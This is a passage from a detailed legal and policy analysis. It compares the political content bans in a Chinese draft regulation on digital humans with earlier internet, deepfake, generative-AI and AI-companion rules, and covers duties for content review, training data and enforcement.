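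Article 7 lists the undesirable content that producers must prevent and resist, including misleading headlines, celebrity scandals, sexual suggestion, gore, horror and cruelty, vulgarity, and dangerous behaviour that children might imitate. It also lists "improper" comments on natural disasters and major accidents. This item has the most obvious political use, since people often criticise officials after a disaster.

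The draft's lower tier almost certainly comes from Article 7 of the 2020 text. The sexual suggestion, gore and incitement to discrimination that Huang lists match three consecutive items there. Article 7 covers discrimination against social groups and regions, while the 2020 text puts ethnic hatred in the illegal tier. The draft's weaker duty on discrimination therefore probably doesn't mean that it treats ethnic hatred as merely undesirable. None of the reports on the draft mentions improper comments on disasters, the most political item in Article 7, so the CAC may have left it out.

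Article 23 of the 2020 provisions bars producers, platforms and users from using "new technologies and applications" such as deep learning and virtual reality for activities that laws or administrative regulations prohibit. Using an avatar to call for secession would therefore have violated it six years before the CAC published the draft.

### The political phrases side by side

The table compares the political items in the general rules with those in English reports of the draft. A dash means that the text has no such item or, in the last column, that no report mentions one.

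| Subject | 2000 Measures, Art. 15 | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 12 (now 13) | 2020 provisions, Art. 6 | July 2026 revision, Art. 24 | The draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Constitution's basic principles | Opposing | – | Opposing | Opposing | – |
| National security | Endangering | Endangering | Endangering | Endangering | Endangering |
| National honour and interests | Harming | Endangering | Harming | Endangering | – |
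| State secrets | Divulging | – | Divulging | Divulging | – |
| State power | Subverting | Inciting subversion | Subverting | Inciting subversion | Inciting subversion |
| The socialist system | – | Inciting overthrow | – | Overthrowing | Inciting overthrow |
| Secession | – | Inciting | – | Inciting | Promoting |
| National unity | Undermining | Undermining | Undermining | Undermining | Undermining |
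| Terrorism and extremism | – | Advocating | Advocating or inciting | Advocating or inciting | Advocating |
| Ethnic hatred | Inciting | Advocating | Inciting | Advocating | – |
| Illegal assemblies and demonstrations | – | – | – | Inciting | – |
| Heroes and martyrs | – | – | Distorting or insulting | Distorting or insulting | Partly, as "historical nihilism" |
| Core socialist values | – | – | – | – | Violating |

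The draft's core political clauses match the Cybersecurity Law item by item. The CAC appears to have copied the law's phrases on security, subversion, the socialist system, secession, unity, and terrorism and extremism. The draft's phrase "promoting" secession is probably a translator's rendering of the verb that the law uses for inciting it.

The draft adds bans on historical nihilism and violations of core socialist values to those in the general rules. The ban on historical nihilism overlaps with the 2020 item on heroes and martyrs but is broader, because a person can reject the Party's account of an event without insulting anyone. The general rules promote core socialist values but do not ban violations of them. For example, under Article 6 of the 2016 Cybersecurity Law, the state encourages people to spread these values online.

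The draft seems to leave out bans on state secrets, ethnic hatred and opposition to the Constitution's principles, though short news reports may simply have omitted them. The omission would make little difference, since the 2000 Measures ban all three.

### The July 2026 revision of the 2000 Measures

The CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security first published a revision of the 2000 Measures for comment in January 2021. On 3 July 2026, the CAC published a reworked version and took comments until 2 August. It made the changes to take account of the amended Cybersecurity Law and public feedback, according to the state news agency Xinhua. The new text has 94 articles in six chapters, by Yicai's count, compared with 27 articles in the original.

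央视新闻 reports that the official reason for the revision is that online services and the ways of managing them have changed profoundly since 2000. This is hard to dispute, since the original Measures have separate rules for bulletin boards but none for livestreams, recommendation algorithms or AI.

#### A longer list of banned content

Article 24 of the revision combines the two older versions of the list. In its first item, the clauses on the Constitution's principles and state secrets come from the 2000 Measures, and nearly everything else comes from the Cybersecurity Law. If the State Council adopts the revision, the political clauses in the draft rules on digital humans will match its main regulation on online content as well as the Cybersecurity Law.

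The revision also adds some political items that the draft lacks. One forbids inciting illegal assemblies, associations, marches or demonstrations that undermine social stability. King, Pan and Roberts found that censors gave priority to collective action, and this item would put something similar into the regulation. Another item protects the honour and reputation of soldiers and veterans as well as heroes and martyrs.

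The revision replaces "rumours" with "false or misleading information" that disturbs economic or social order. The new wording is clearer in that it no longer depends on what counts as a rumour, but it is also broader, because a true statement can mislead. It might cover, for example, an avatar that accurately listed failed local banks but left out the ones that recovered.

The lower tier would become more political too. Article 25 gives only a few examples of undesirable content, and the first is "hyping" major policies, emergencies and major legal cases. Even true stories can be hyped, so an operator could get into trouble if its virtual newsreader covered one too often or too excitedly. Providers would have to keep undesirable content out of prominent positions, and the duty to stop, record and report would cover both tiers.

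#### More people under the ban

Article 24 would bind users of internet information services as well as providers, the only group that Article 15 of the 2000 Measures covers. A brand streaming on Douyin would therefore be directly subject to the main list.

Article 30 would forbid anyone to supply data, technology, software, advertising or payment services to people they know are making or spreading forbidden content. A firm that rented an animation engine to a shop would break this rule if it kept supplying the engine after learning that the shop's avatar was campaigning for secession, but not if it didn't know what the avatar would say. Chinese criminal law already punishes knowing technical help with online crimes in serious cases, but the revision would also cover help with content that isn't criminal.

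Another provision, Article 29, would let the authorities use other legislation to take "necessary measures" against people abroad who spread content on the list and harm China's national security and public interests. It doesn't specify the measures, but blocking the service is the obvious one.

#### What it says about AI

The revision has a separate section on "intelligent information services", meaning internet services that use AI. Their providers would have to manage generated content through technical means, human review or other methods, and label it as laws, regulations and mandatory national standards require. Nobody could maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide the labels. Yicai reports that companies also could not force people to use AI services. The section would also bar using algorithms to disrupt public opinion or evade supervision.

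The general list would apply to AI-generated text as it does to text people write, and the AI section would add duties to manage and label generated text. None of the reported provisions creates a separate list of political bans for AI.

Supporters see the revision as a way to make companies take more responsibility. Wang Limei, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that clear duties would push platforms to invest in content review instead of relying on "safe harbour" rules, which protect a platform that removes content after learning of it. But a platform without that protection also has good reason to remove lawful content.

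Lawyers and journalists outside China describe the revision more as consolidation. 射手矢, 森脇 and colleagues (2026), in *China Legal Update*, a Japanese law firm's newsletter, write that it brings existing rules on platforms, accounts and AI into the basic regulation. MLex's *China seeks to rewrite internet rulebook, expand AI and platform oversight* (2026) describes it as an attempt to create a single compliance framework, but one that would significantly expand oversight. Both descriptions seem right, because much of the content is familiar but would now have the State Council's authority and apply to more people.

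The revision was still a draft when the Japanese newsletter came out on 27 August, and there is no sign that the State Council has adopted it since.

#### What it would change for digital humans

The State Council outranks the CAC, so the revised Measures would prevail if the two texts conflicted, but they hardly conflict on political content. The revised Measures would mainly give the draft a firmer and more modern legal basis, including for its duties on labelling and on service users.

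The revision would also give regulators stronger enforcement powers. The cap on the fines that ministries can create doesn't apply to the State Council, so the CAC could rely on the revised Measures if the draft's fines seemed too small. The 2000 Measures mostly assign penalties to the telecoms authorities and the police, because the CAC did not exist when the State Council wrote them. A State Council notice gave the CAC authority over online content in 2014, and the revision would write that role into the regulation.

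The revision would not provide a clear basis for everything in the draft. Article 24 covers insults to heroes and martyrs but not historical nihilism in general. The draft's ban on violating core socialist values would still have no direct counterpart in the general list.

### The June 2026 rules for creators

News reports in June 2026 described new rules that ban eleven activities by online creators. The CAC and four other bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator, had issued the rules on 29 May, according to GMT8 Press' *The State Internet Information Office and four other departments jointly published* (2026). The rules took effect on 1 September. They formally apply to "multi-channel distribution services", mostly agencies that sign up streamers and influencers and manage their accounts. They would probably also cover an agency that manages a virtual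 idol's accounts.

The eleven activities don't appear to repeat the political list. The examples in *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules* (Zheng, 2026) are ways of winning attention, such as making up topics to confuse the public, spreading fake or speculative information, and passing off old news to mislead people. The CAC said such tactics stir up public emotion, social antagonism and regional discrimination.

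The rules' ban on "maliciously collecting and rehashing negative information" could still have a political use, because the information need not be false. An agency whose avatar read out every food scandal in a city over the past ten years could break the rule even if each item were accurate, depending on what regulators count as malicious.

The authorities could already act against individual creators. Zheng reports that about three months before the new rules took effect, cyber police punished two people for posts mocking a village official over "gold" earrings.

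### What would apply without the draft

All of the draft's core political bans would still apply to an avatar's operator if the CAC abandoned the draft, because Article 13 of the amended Cybersecurity Law covers each of them and applies to every individual and organisation. The brand on Douyin could not argue that the law's bans apply only to websites, only to AI companies or only to human speakers.

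If the brand's avatar told viewers to support Taiwanese independence, the brand would violate the Cybersecurity Law and, as a content producer, the 2020 provisions. Once Douyin discovered the remark, it would have to stop the transmission, save the records and report it. The police could punish the brand under public order law, and prosecutors could bring charges if someone had scripted the remark to incite secession.

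A few bans would depend on the draft rather than the general rules, including the ban on historical nihilism in cases that don't involve heroes or martyrs. For example, a history avatar might give a foreign historian's estimate of the deaths in the famine of 1959–61, which is much higher than official accounts suggest. The estimate wouldn't insult anyone or call for any action, so the only obvious category for it in the general rules would be false information, and the estimate might well be right.

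The ban on violating core socialist values has no clear basis in higher legislation. An avatar that told young viewers that hard work is pointless would conflict with "dedication", one of the twelve values, but would be unlikely to endanger national security. On paper, the CAC therefore has only weak authority to punish such a remark. Courts may decline to apply a departmental rule that conflicts with a law or State Council regulation, but a small company would take a considerable risk by relying on that.

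The draft expressly bans generating forbidden content, but the 2000 Measures and the 2020 provisions already forbid "producing" it, which could cover a sentence that a model writes even if a filter then deletes it. The draft would still remove some doubt about whether software output counts as production.

Most of the draft's practical effect on political speech would therefore come from its duties and penalties. The general rules make the remark about Taiwan illegal, but they were not written for a chain in which one company supplies the model, another rents out the avatar and a third broadcasts it. The draft would give each company its own duties to monitor and keep records, and would give the CAC a specific fine to impose on any company that fails to carry them out.

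## The earlier rules on deepfakes and generative AI

The general list of forbidden content took shape when people wrote nearly everything that appeared online. The CAC then extended it to machine-made material through two sets of rules, both of which already apply to many digital humans. The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services, in force since 10 January 2023, mainly regulate what people make with deepfake tools. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, regulate what a model produces.

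### The ban reaches deepfakes

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. It is broader than "deepfake" because it includes non-deceptive uses, such as a synthetic voice that announces train times.

Chinese regulators had rules covering virtual figures before 2023. In *虚拟数字人系列之六* (2022), an analysis of the deep synthesis rules, the lawyers Duan (段), Xu (徐) and Wang (王) point to 2021 rules on livestream selling that required shopping platforms to carry out a security assessment when sellers used virtual figures.

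The CAC published a draft of the deep synthesis provisions in January 2022. In an explanatory note, it warned that people were using the technology to spread illegal information, defame others and commit fraud by impersonation, which could even endanger national security and social stability. It also cited a Communist Party plan that called for rules on deepfakes.

Article 6 of that draft expressly banned information "inciting subversion of State power" (*Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Creemers, 2022). The final Article 6 doesn't mention subversion, secession or national unity. It forbids any organisation or individual to use deep synthesis services to make, copy, publish or spread information that laws or administrative regulations prohibit. It also forbids using them for prohibited activities, such as endangering national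 security and interests or harming the country's image.

The change did not narrow the ban. Higher legislation prohibits incitement to subversion and secession, so a deepfake that calls for either also violates Article 6. Because the article refers to other legislation, the deepfake ban will expand without an amendment if the State Council adopts the July 2026 revision of its internet rules, which adds an item on illegal assemblies.

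The words about the country's image are harder to interpret, since the general list protects "honour and interests" instead. Article 6 treats harm to the image as an example of what higher legislation already prohibits, so it is doubtful whether an unflattering but otherwise lawful deepfake, such as a satirical advertisement for a smoggy city, would violate the article.

The final text also bars providers and users from making or spreading fake news. In Chinese internet regulation, "news" includes reports and comment on politics, the economy, military matters and foreign affairs. A user who made a video of a virtual newsreader announcing an invented cabinet reshuffle would violate this ban, even if the story was favorable to the government.

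### Checks on inputs, results and tools

Article 10 requires service providers to review both users' input and the generated results, by technical or manual means. If a customer of an avatar website types a script, uploads a photograph and chooses a background, the provider has to check those materials and then the finished video. Checking only the script would miss a harmless greeting delivered by an avatar of a national leader, or a map behind the presenter that leaves out Taiwan.

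The provider must review what a customer makes, even a video that nobody else is meant to see. That was already a large change from rules that dealt mainly with posts.

The same article requires providers to build a database of features for recognising illegal and undesirable content, with standards and procedures for adding entries. It doesn't specify the features, which could include forbidden phrases or digital fingerprints that let software recognise known images. Each provider keeps its own database, so private companies decide which political phrases to include, and it is safer for them to include too many than too few.

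The database also covers "undesirable" content, which goes beyond what Article 6 bans. This category comes from the CAC's own 2020 rules, and much of what it includes is not illegal under any higher legislation, but providers must still look for it and deal with it.

A provider that finds either kind of content must act on it, save the records and report it. It must also take measures against the customer, such as a warning, restricted functions, suspension or closure of the account. Article 9 makes this easier by requiring providers to verify users' real identities before letting them publish. The English text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, mistranslates the recipient of these reports as the "telecommunications department". The official Chinese text names the internet information departments,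 meaning the CAC and its local offices.

Article 15 also requires a security assessment for tools that generate or edit biometric information, such as faces and voices. The same requirement covers tools that generate or edit "special objects, scenes" and other non-biometric information that might involve national security, the national image, national interests or the public interest. The provider or technical supporter can do the assessment itself or hire a professional body.

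Nearly any AI avatar tool would need an assessment because of the face and voice alone. The second category matters for what surrounds the figure, such as a military parade, a flag or a government building. General-purpose image generators can produce all of these, and the provisions don't define a "special" scene, so developers can hardly argue that the category is irrelevant. The January 2022 draft covered only tools for editing such material. The final text also covered tools for generating it, and added the national image and national interests to the list of concerns.

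The final text is weaker on punishment than the January draft, which would have let regulators fine companies 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for failing in duties such as content review. Article 22 of the final provisions creates no fines of its own and refers to penalties in other laws and administrative regulations.

### Which digital humans the deepfake rules covered

The deep synthesis provisions cover a digital human through its parts. Duan, Xu and Wang, writing about the draft in June 2022, matched each part of a virtual human to one of the technologies it listed:

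| Part or use of the virtual human | Deep synthesis technology |
|---|---|
| Appearance, with or without a real model | Face generation or face replacement |
| Voice | Text-to-speech or voice conversion |
| Movements of a figure driven by a person | Posture manipulation |
| A virtual idol's concert | Music generation and editing of background sound |
| A dead performer's return to the stage | Three-dimensional reconstruction |
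| Conversation with a virtual boyfriend or girlfriend | Question-and-answer text generation |

The final text made the link more direct by adding technology for generating or editing "digital characters" (数字人物) to Article 23's item on virtual scenes. It gives three-dimensional reconstruction and digital simulation as examples. Even so, Xie, Ren and Zhou wrote in April 2026 only that virtual idol apps "may" come under the provisions.

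Their caution makes sense, because the definition still requires "generative or synthesising" algorithms. An animator can draw a presenter frame by frame and add an actor's recorded voice without using such an algorithm, so the provisions probably did not cover a presenter made this way.

It is less clear whether motion capture, which records a performer's movements and transfers them to a computer model of a body, counts as posture manipulation. Duan, Xu and Wang treated it that way, but the January draft defined the term as manipulating the physical movements of people in images or videos. That definition fits an altered video of a real dancer better than a three-dimensional model. The final text dropped the definition and added "digital simulation", which supports their reading but does not settle the question.

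The provisions cover some figures only partly. *虚拟数字人系列之一*, the first article in the same series, by He (何), Song (宋) and colleagues, gives the virtual singer Luo Tianyi (洛天依) as an example of a virtual idol. The provisions would cover her synthetic voice even if animators had made all her movements by hand. This is rather arbitrary for a ban on political speech, because two avatars could make the same remark about Tibet and only the one with a synthetic voice would trigger the duties to review content and maintain a database.

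The other large gap concerns service users. Article 6 binds everyone, including a brand that rents an avatar. But the duties to review content, keep a database, verify identities and save logs fall on providers, and Article 22's penalties for violating the provisions apply to providers and technical supporters. A brand must avoid forbidden content, but the provisions don't require it to set up a system for catching any.

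### From published speech to model output

ChatGPT appeared five days after the CAC and two ministries signed the deep synthesis provisions. The provisions cover chatbots because they define deep synthesis to include question-and-answer dialogue. But they mostly assume that a user decides what to make and the provider checks it, which doesn't describe chatbots well because a user may have no idea what the answer will be.

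The CAC published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023 and issued the final version with six other bodies that July. Article 4 requires those who provide or use generative AI services to uphold core socialist values. It also bans generating content that incites subversion, the overthrow of the socialist system or secession, and several related kinds of content.

Suppose a visitor asks a travel agency's avatar for a slogan supporting Taiwanese independence, and the model behind it writes one that only the visitor sees. Under a rule about publication, the agency could argue that it had published nothing and that the visitor had asked for the slogan. Article 4 prohibits generating such content, so neither the small audience nor the visitor's request is an obvious defence.

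Article 9 makes the provider of a generative AI service legally responsible as a "producer of online information content", the role that the 2020 rules give to a person who writes a post. A company is therefore responsible for the text its model generates roughly as if the company had written it.

There is a reasonable case for holding the provider responsible for its model's answers. The provider chose the training data, can test the model and is the only party able to fix it. If only users were responsible, there would be nobody to punish when an innocent question got a subversive answer. But a language model can respond differently to small changes in wording, and no provider can read every possible answer in advance. The measures deal with users who misuse a service, but they don't excuse the provider when a user has worked hard to trick the model.

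More companies also count as providers under the generative AI measures. Under the deep synthesis provisions, a firm that supplies a language model to an avatar company may be only a technical supporter, with no duty to review what the avatar's users write. Article 22 of the measures includes companies that offer their models through a programming interface, which lets other firms' software use them. Huang advises retailers that services "to the public" are not limited to consumer services. On that reading, the model firm and the avatar company could both be responsible for the same sentence.

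The measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a bank could test an avatar on its own staff without complying with them. Under Article 2, other state rules on news publishing, film production and artistic creation take precedence where they exist. This does not generally exempt an AI actor in a film, so Xie, Ren and Zhou go a little too far when they describe these activities as outside the measures.

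#### Training data

Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take effective measures to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Xie, Ren and Zhou advise providers to keep a register of where the data came from.

The article does not expressly ban politically forbidden text from the training data, but the ban on output gives companies a reason to remove it, since a model is less likely to repeat an argument that rarely appears in its training data. Technical standards later added numerical criteria. A diverse collection of writing about Taiwan would include arguments for independence, and a model trained without them would probably be worse at recognising one in a customer's question. The measures don't explain how to weigh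 diversity against the ban. A cautious company will put the ban first, because a regulator can notice a forbidden answer much more easily than a missing point of view.

When data is labelled during development, Article 8 requires providers to give the labellers clear rules, train them and check samples of their work. Labellers often choose between several answers to the same question, and engineers use those choices to train the model to prefer some kinds of answer. A labelling guide can therefore lead the model to follow a political line that it did not learn from the original training text.

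#### Correction after a bad answer

Deleting a post normally solves the problem for that copy, but a model may give the same answer to the next person who asks, even after the first answer is deleted. Article 14 therefore requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through further training or other measures, and report it to the authorities.

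At the travel agency, engineers might first block questions about independence. They could then train the model on many versions of the visitor's request, each paired with an acceptable reply, and test it again. Too little training might leave the model vulnerable to the same request in English, while too much might make it refuse to give the times of ferries to Taiwan.

The April 2023 draft gave providers three months to prevent banned content from recurring, through retraining and similar methods. The final text dropped this deadline. The change probably helps smaller companies, because an avatar business that rents its model usually can't retrain it and has to rely on filters or its supplier.

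The final measures also relaxed several other duties. The April draft required providers to guarantee that training data was accurate, whereas the final Article 7 requires effective measures to improve its accuracy. However, the CAC tightened the political ban by adding national security, interests and image to the list, although it also inserted "inciting" before subversion. It was willing to accept imperfect accuracy from a new technology but did not write a similar allowance into the political ban.

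### The political wording compared

In the table, "by reference" means a text covers the subject only through its general ban on anything higher legislation prohibits. A dash means the text has no item on the subject. For the draft, a dash means no news or legal summary mentions one.

| Subject | Deep synthesis provisions, Art. 6 | Generative AI measures, Art. 4 | The draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Endangering | Endangering | Endangering |
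| National interests | Endangering | Endangering | – |
| National image | Harming | Harming | – |
| State power | By reference | Inciting subversion | Inciting subversion |
| The socialist system | By reference | Inciting overthrow | Inciting overthrow |
| Secession | By reference | Inciting | Promoting |
| National unity | By reference | Undermining | Undermining |
| Terrorism and extremism | By reference | Advocating | Advocating |
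| Ethnic hatred | By reference | Advocating | – |
| Historical nihilism | – | – | Banned |
| Core socialist values | – | Duty to uphold | Ban on violating |

The draft resembles the generative AI measures much more closely than the deepfake rules, and like the measures, it bans generating certain content. The Latham & Watkins alert *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes a ban of this kind in the 2026 companion rules, so content bans for AI services now usually take this form.

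The last row of the table helps explain one of the draft's odder clauses. The generative AI measures already required AI services to uphold core socialist values, and the draft turns that duty into a prohibition. This precedent does not give the clause a firmer legal basis, because the measures are themselves only a departmental rule.

### What the draft adds

The draft extends the existing rules on deep synthesis and AI-generated content to avatars, as described in an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' analysis. It also covers figures made without AI, which those rules mostly don't cover. The next table shows the difference.

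| Service | Deep synthesis provisions | Generative AI measures | The draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-animated presenter with a recorded voice | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Motion-capture idol with the performer's own voice | Unclear | No | Yes |
| AI-generated face and voice reading a person's script | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| AI avatar driven by a language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text-only chatbot | Yes | Yes | No |

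For the first two figures, the draft imposes duties that previously applied only when AI was used. This is hard to justify for political content. A person writes or speaks every word a hand-animated presenter says, just as in an ordinary video, and the general internet rules already cover ordinary videos.

The duties on service users are the larger change. As Huang describes Article 15 of the draft, users as well as providers would need emergency plans and a system for managing the "orientation" of content, on top of risk monitoring and logs. A cosmetics brand that rents an avatar, for example, would need its own system. *Orientation* (导向) is an official term for steering content in the approved direction. Its political sense is clear from Article 4 of the deep synthesis provisions, which requires a correct "political direction" and "public opinion orientation".

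Du Cuilan, of the national computer emergency response centre, told Huanqiu that the draft is the first to distinguish four responsible groups in digital human services. That is true of digital humans, but the deep synthesis provisions had already defined providers, technical supporters and users, and the rules on labelling AI content, in force since September 2025, had given duties to dissemination platforms. The draft is new mostly in how much it would require of users. Du says they would have the same responsibilities as providers for disclosing the avatar's identity, reviewing content and responding to emergencies.

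The draft also requires stricter review. The deep synthesis provisions let a provider use technical or manual methods, so automatic filtering alone can be enough. Huang describes the draft as requiring both technical means and human review. A brand that rents an avatar to save on staff might therefore have to pay someone to monitor an overnight livestream.

Some of the older duties, such as keeping a database of features and correcting a model through training, have no reported equivalent in the draft. These duties would still apply to AI avatars, because the draft would have the same rank as the two earlier sets of rules and nothing suggests that it would repeal them. An avatar company that runs its own language model would have to comply with all three sets of rules.

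## The 2026 rules on AI companions

Avatars that people regularly confide in already come under a further set of rules. On 10 April 2026, a week after the draft came out, the CAC and four other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services (the companion rules), which took effect on 15 July. Their political clauses are nearly the same as the draft's and have already gone through public consultation, so they give some idea of what may happen to the draft's wording.

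### What Article 8 bans

Article 8 lists what a companion service must not do. The first item, according to the Chinese wording in Guo's (郭) report, forbids generating content that endangers the country's security, honour and interests. The same item covers inciting people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country, and undermining national unity. The full text, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, also lists terrorism, extremism, historical nihilism, violations of core socialist values, illegal religious activities, ethnic hatred, antagonism between groups, obscenity, rumours and defamation.

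The bans on historical nihilism and violations of core socialist values, which go beyond the general internet rules, are now in force for AI companions. A companion app that gave its user a foreign historian's estimate of famine deaths could therefore violate Article 8. The bans won't apply to a virtual museum guide that gives the same estimate unless the CAC adopts the draft.

Most of the other items in Article 8 protect users from self-harm, manipulation and emotional dependence. One also protects the state by forbidding content that coaxes out state secrets or "work secrets" (internal official information below the level of a state secret). A companion that asked a soldier friendly questions about the day's exercises could violate this item without expressing any political opinion.

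Companions are also more likely than sales avatars to discuss politics, because people tell them about their lives. Suppose a user who has lost a house to a redevelopment project says that the whole government should go. Article 13 requires the provider to generate calming replies if it finds the user in a state of extreme emotion, and a companion could easily reply with a sympathetic "you're right". A strict official might treat that reply as subversive content. The same words would be harmless in a conversation about noisy neighbours, so a filter that checked each reply separately would miss the difference.

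Article 11 also requires training data to conform to core socialist values, which the generative AI measures don't expressly require. It also directs providers to make output safer through methods such as negative sampling (training on examples of what not to produce) and adversarial training (training on hostile prompts). These instructions conflict if read literally, because a call for secession included as a bad example doesn't conform to those values. Presumably the CAC means the values requirement to apply to the dataset as a whole.

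### The political list grew during consultation

Article 7 of the CAC's December 2025 consultation text had a much shorter political list. It didn't mention subversion, the socialist system, secession or the unity of the state. In the table, a dash means the text has no such item or, in the last column, that no report on the draft mentions one.

| Subject | Companion rules, December 2025, Art. 7 | Companion rules, final text, Art. 8 | The draft |
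|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Endangering | Endangering | Endangering |
| National honour and interests | Harming | Endangering | – |
| State power | – | Inciting subversion | Inciting subversion |
| The socialist system | – | Inciting overthrow | Inciting overthrow |
| Secession | – | Inciting | Promoting |
| National unity | – | Undermining | Undermining |
| Terrorism and extremism | – | Advocating | Advocating |
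| Historical nihilism | – | Advocating | Banned |
| Core socialist values | – | Violating | Violating |
| Illegal religious activities | Conducting | Conducting | – |
| Ethnic relations | Undermining ethnic unity | Advocating hatred or discrimination | – |
| Antagonism between groups | – | Inciting | – |
| Rumours | Spreading, where they disrupt economic and social order | Spreading | Banned |

Several of the additions made little legal difference. The December ban on endangering national security already covered calls for subversion or secession, because the National Security Law defines security broadly, and the Cybersecurity Law also banned both. The items on historical nihilism, core socialist values and antagonism between groups do extend the restrictions. The item on rumours also became broader, because a rumour no longer has to disrupt anything.

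Neither text explains why the list grew. One plausible reason is that by April the CAC was using a common list for both sets of rules, since the final Article 8 contains every political item that reports attribute to the draft. If so, the draft may also contain some Article 8 items that those reports don't mention, such as those on national honour and ethnic hatred.

The CAC did relax other requirements. The December text required a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised suicide, while the final text requires the provider to offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The final text also drops a ban on imitating an elderly user's relatives. Under the December text, companies needed separate consent to train models on any of a user's conversations, but the final text requires it only for sensitive personal information.

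Some non-political rules became stricter. The December text allowed emotional companionship for children with a guardian's consent, but the final text bans virtual partners and relatives for all minors. It also adds fines. Where no higher legislation sets a penalty, regulators can fine a provider that refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one. The maximum fines are the same as in the draft rules on digital humans.

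The consultation led to many changes, but the political list either grew or stayed the same in substance. This is a single case, though the consultations on the deepfake and generative AI rules didn't narrow the political bans either. A company commenting on the digital human draft probably had a reasonable chance of changing a technical duty but very little chance of removing a political clause.

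### Emotional interaction or human appearance

The companion rules apply to AI services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction through text, images, sound or video. The draft rules on digital humans instead apply to virtual figures that look human, with or without an emotional relationship.

The final Article 2 added the word "continuing". The December text covered emotional interaction in general, and Jia and Long noted that this term might need further clarification. The final article also exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

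Because of that condition, companies can't avoid the rules just by calling a product educational. The rules don't cover an English tutor that only corrects grammar, but they may well cover one that remembers a pupil's parents are divorcing and asks about it every night.

The two tests give different results for fairly similar products:

| Service | Companion rules | The draft |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app with a lifelike animated face | Yes | Yes |
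| Virtual boyfriend that communicates only by text | Yes | No |
| Sales avatar in a livestream | No | Yes |
| Virtual newsreader | No | Yes |
| Virtual friend whom an actor plays through motion capture | Probably not | Yes |
| Text-only chatbot that explains a bank's fees | No | No |

The companion rules probably don't cover the actor's virtual friend, because they apply only to services that use AI to imitate a person. Neither text covers the bank's chatbot, but it still can't generate calls for secession, because the generative AI measures and the Cybersecurity Law apply to it. Latham & Watkins stress that the companion rules supplement the earlier AI rules.

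Duan, Wang and colleagues say the two tests differ because the companion rules address risks from how an algorithm deals with people, while the draft addresses risks from whose identity the algorithm appears under. They also argue that a face doesn't necessarily strengthen emotional attachment, because a companion with only text or a voice leaves more to the user's imagination.

This is a good reason to have separate rules on dependence and impersonation, but it doesn't explain why each text needs its own political list. A call for Tibetan independence is forbidden whether a virtual boyfriend types it or a newsreader reads it aloud. The main difference is the size of the audience, and neither list varies with audience size.

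The scope of the companion rules is still partly unclear. Dong Huijuan (董慧娟) and Wang Bin (汪彬), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), argue that the final rules need better definitions and should state more clearly whom they regulate. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. The December text defined a provider as an organisation or individual that uses AI to offer a companion service, but the final text omits the definition. Article 8 doesn't make clear whether a firm that supplies the language model for someone else's companion app is also a provider. The digital-human draft addresses this more directly, with a separate category for technical supporters.

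Lawyers also disagree about whether the rules cover foreign companies. Jia and Long thought the December text could cover services from abroad. Latham & Watkins think the final text probably doesn't, because it doesn't mention foreign providers, whereas they read the generative AI measures as expressly covering them.

### Who must not generate or disseminate

The consultation also narrowed who the political ban covers and what it prohibits. The December article applied to "providing and using" (提供和使用) companion services and banned "generating and disseminating" (生成、传播) the listed content. Xinhua's *China seeks public feedback on draft rules for anthropomorphic AI services* (2025) reported that the ban applied to providers and users. The final article applies only to "providing" and, for this content, bans only "generating". Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Interim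 Measures for the Administration of Humanised Interactive* (2026) describes it as a ban on providers.

The draft is closer to the December text. Huang's Chinese summary of the draft's content articles uses both verbs, and the draft requires service users as well as providers to manage content.

However, "users" refers to different people in the two texts. In the companion rules, a user is the person talking to the companion. Under the December wording, someone who persuaded a virtual girlfriend to write a separatist slogan would have broken the rule, even if nobody else saw it. In the digital human draft, the service user would be the brand behind a sales avatar, not the customer talking to it.

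Article 8 of the final companion rules therefore doesn't cover the person using a companion at home, but the conversation isn't necessarily private. Article 14 of the generative AI measures requires a provider that finds a user doing something illegal with its service to act against the user, keep records and report it to the authorities. The December draft of the companion rules also required providers to report users who posed a "major" safety risk, but didn't define the risk. The corresponding article in the final rules covers risks in the service itself and requires providers to keep records, but not to report.

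Dropping "disseminating" makes sense for a product whose output usually goes to one person. If the companion tells its user to support Taiwanese independence, the provider has already broken the rule by generating the remark. If the user then posts a recording on Douyin, the Cybersecurity Law covers the post.

If the companion had a human face, the draft rules on digital humans might also cover the person who posted the recording, because their definition of a service user includes people who copy and publish content. Douyin would also have duties as a dissemination platform. A livestream avatar normally speaks to a crowd, so the CAC has less reason to drop "disseminating" from this draft than it had with the companion rules.

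### Doubao and Qwen withdraw user-created characters

Two of China's best-known AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, removed a feature for creating custom "agents" (智能体) as the companion rules took effect. These agents included characters with a set personality and a memory of earlier conversations. Both apps had announced that the feature would end on 15 July, the day the rules came into force, according to *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), an article by Cui Shuang (崔爽) published a week earlier in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

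Doubao's notice cited an "adjustment of product functions" as the reason. Cui quotes no reason from Qwen. The shared date strongly suggests a link to the companion rules, but neither notice mentions them in Cui's account.

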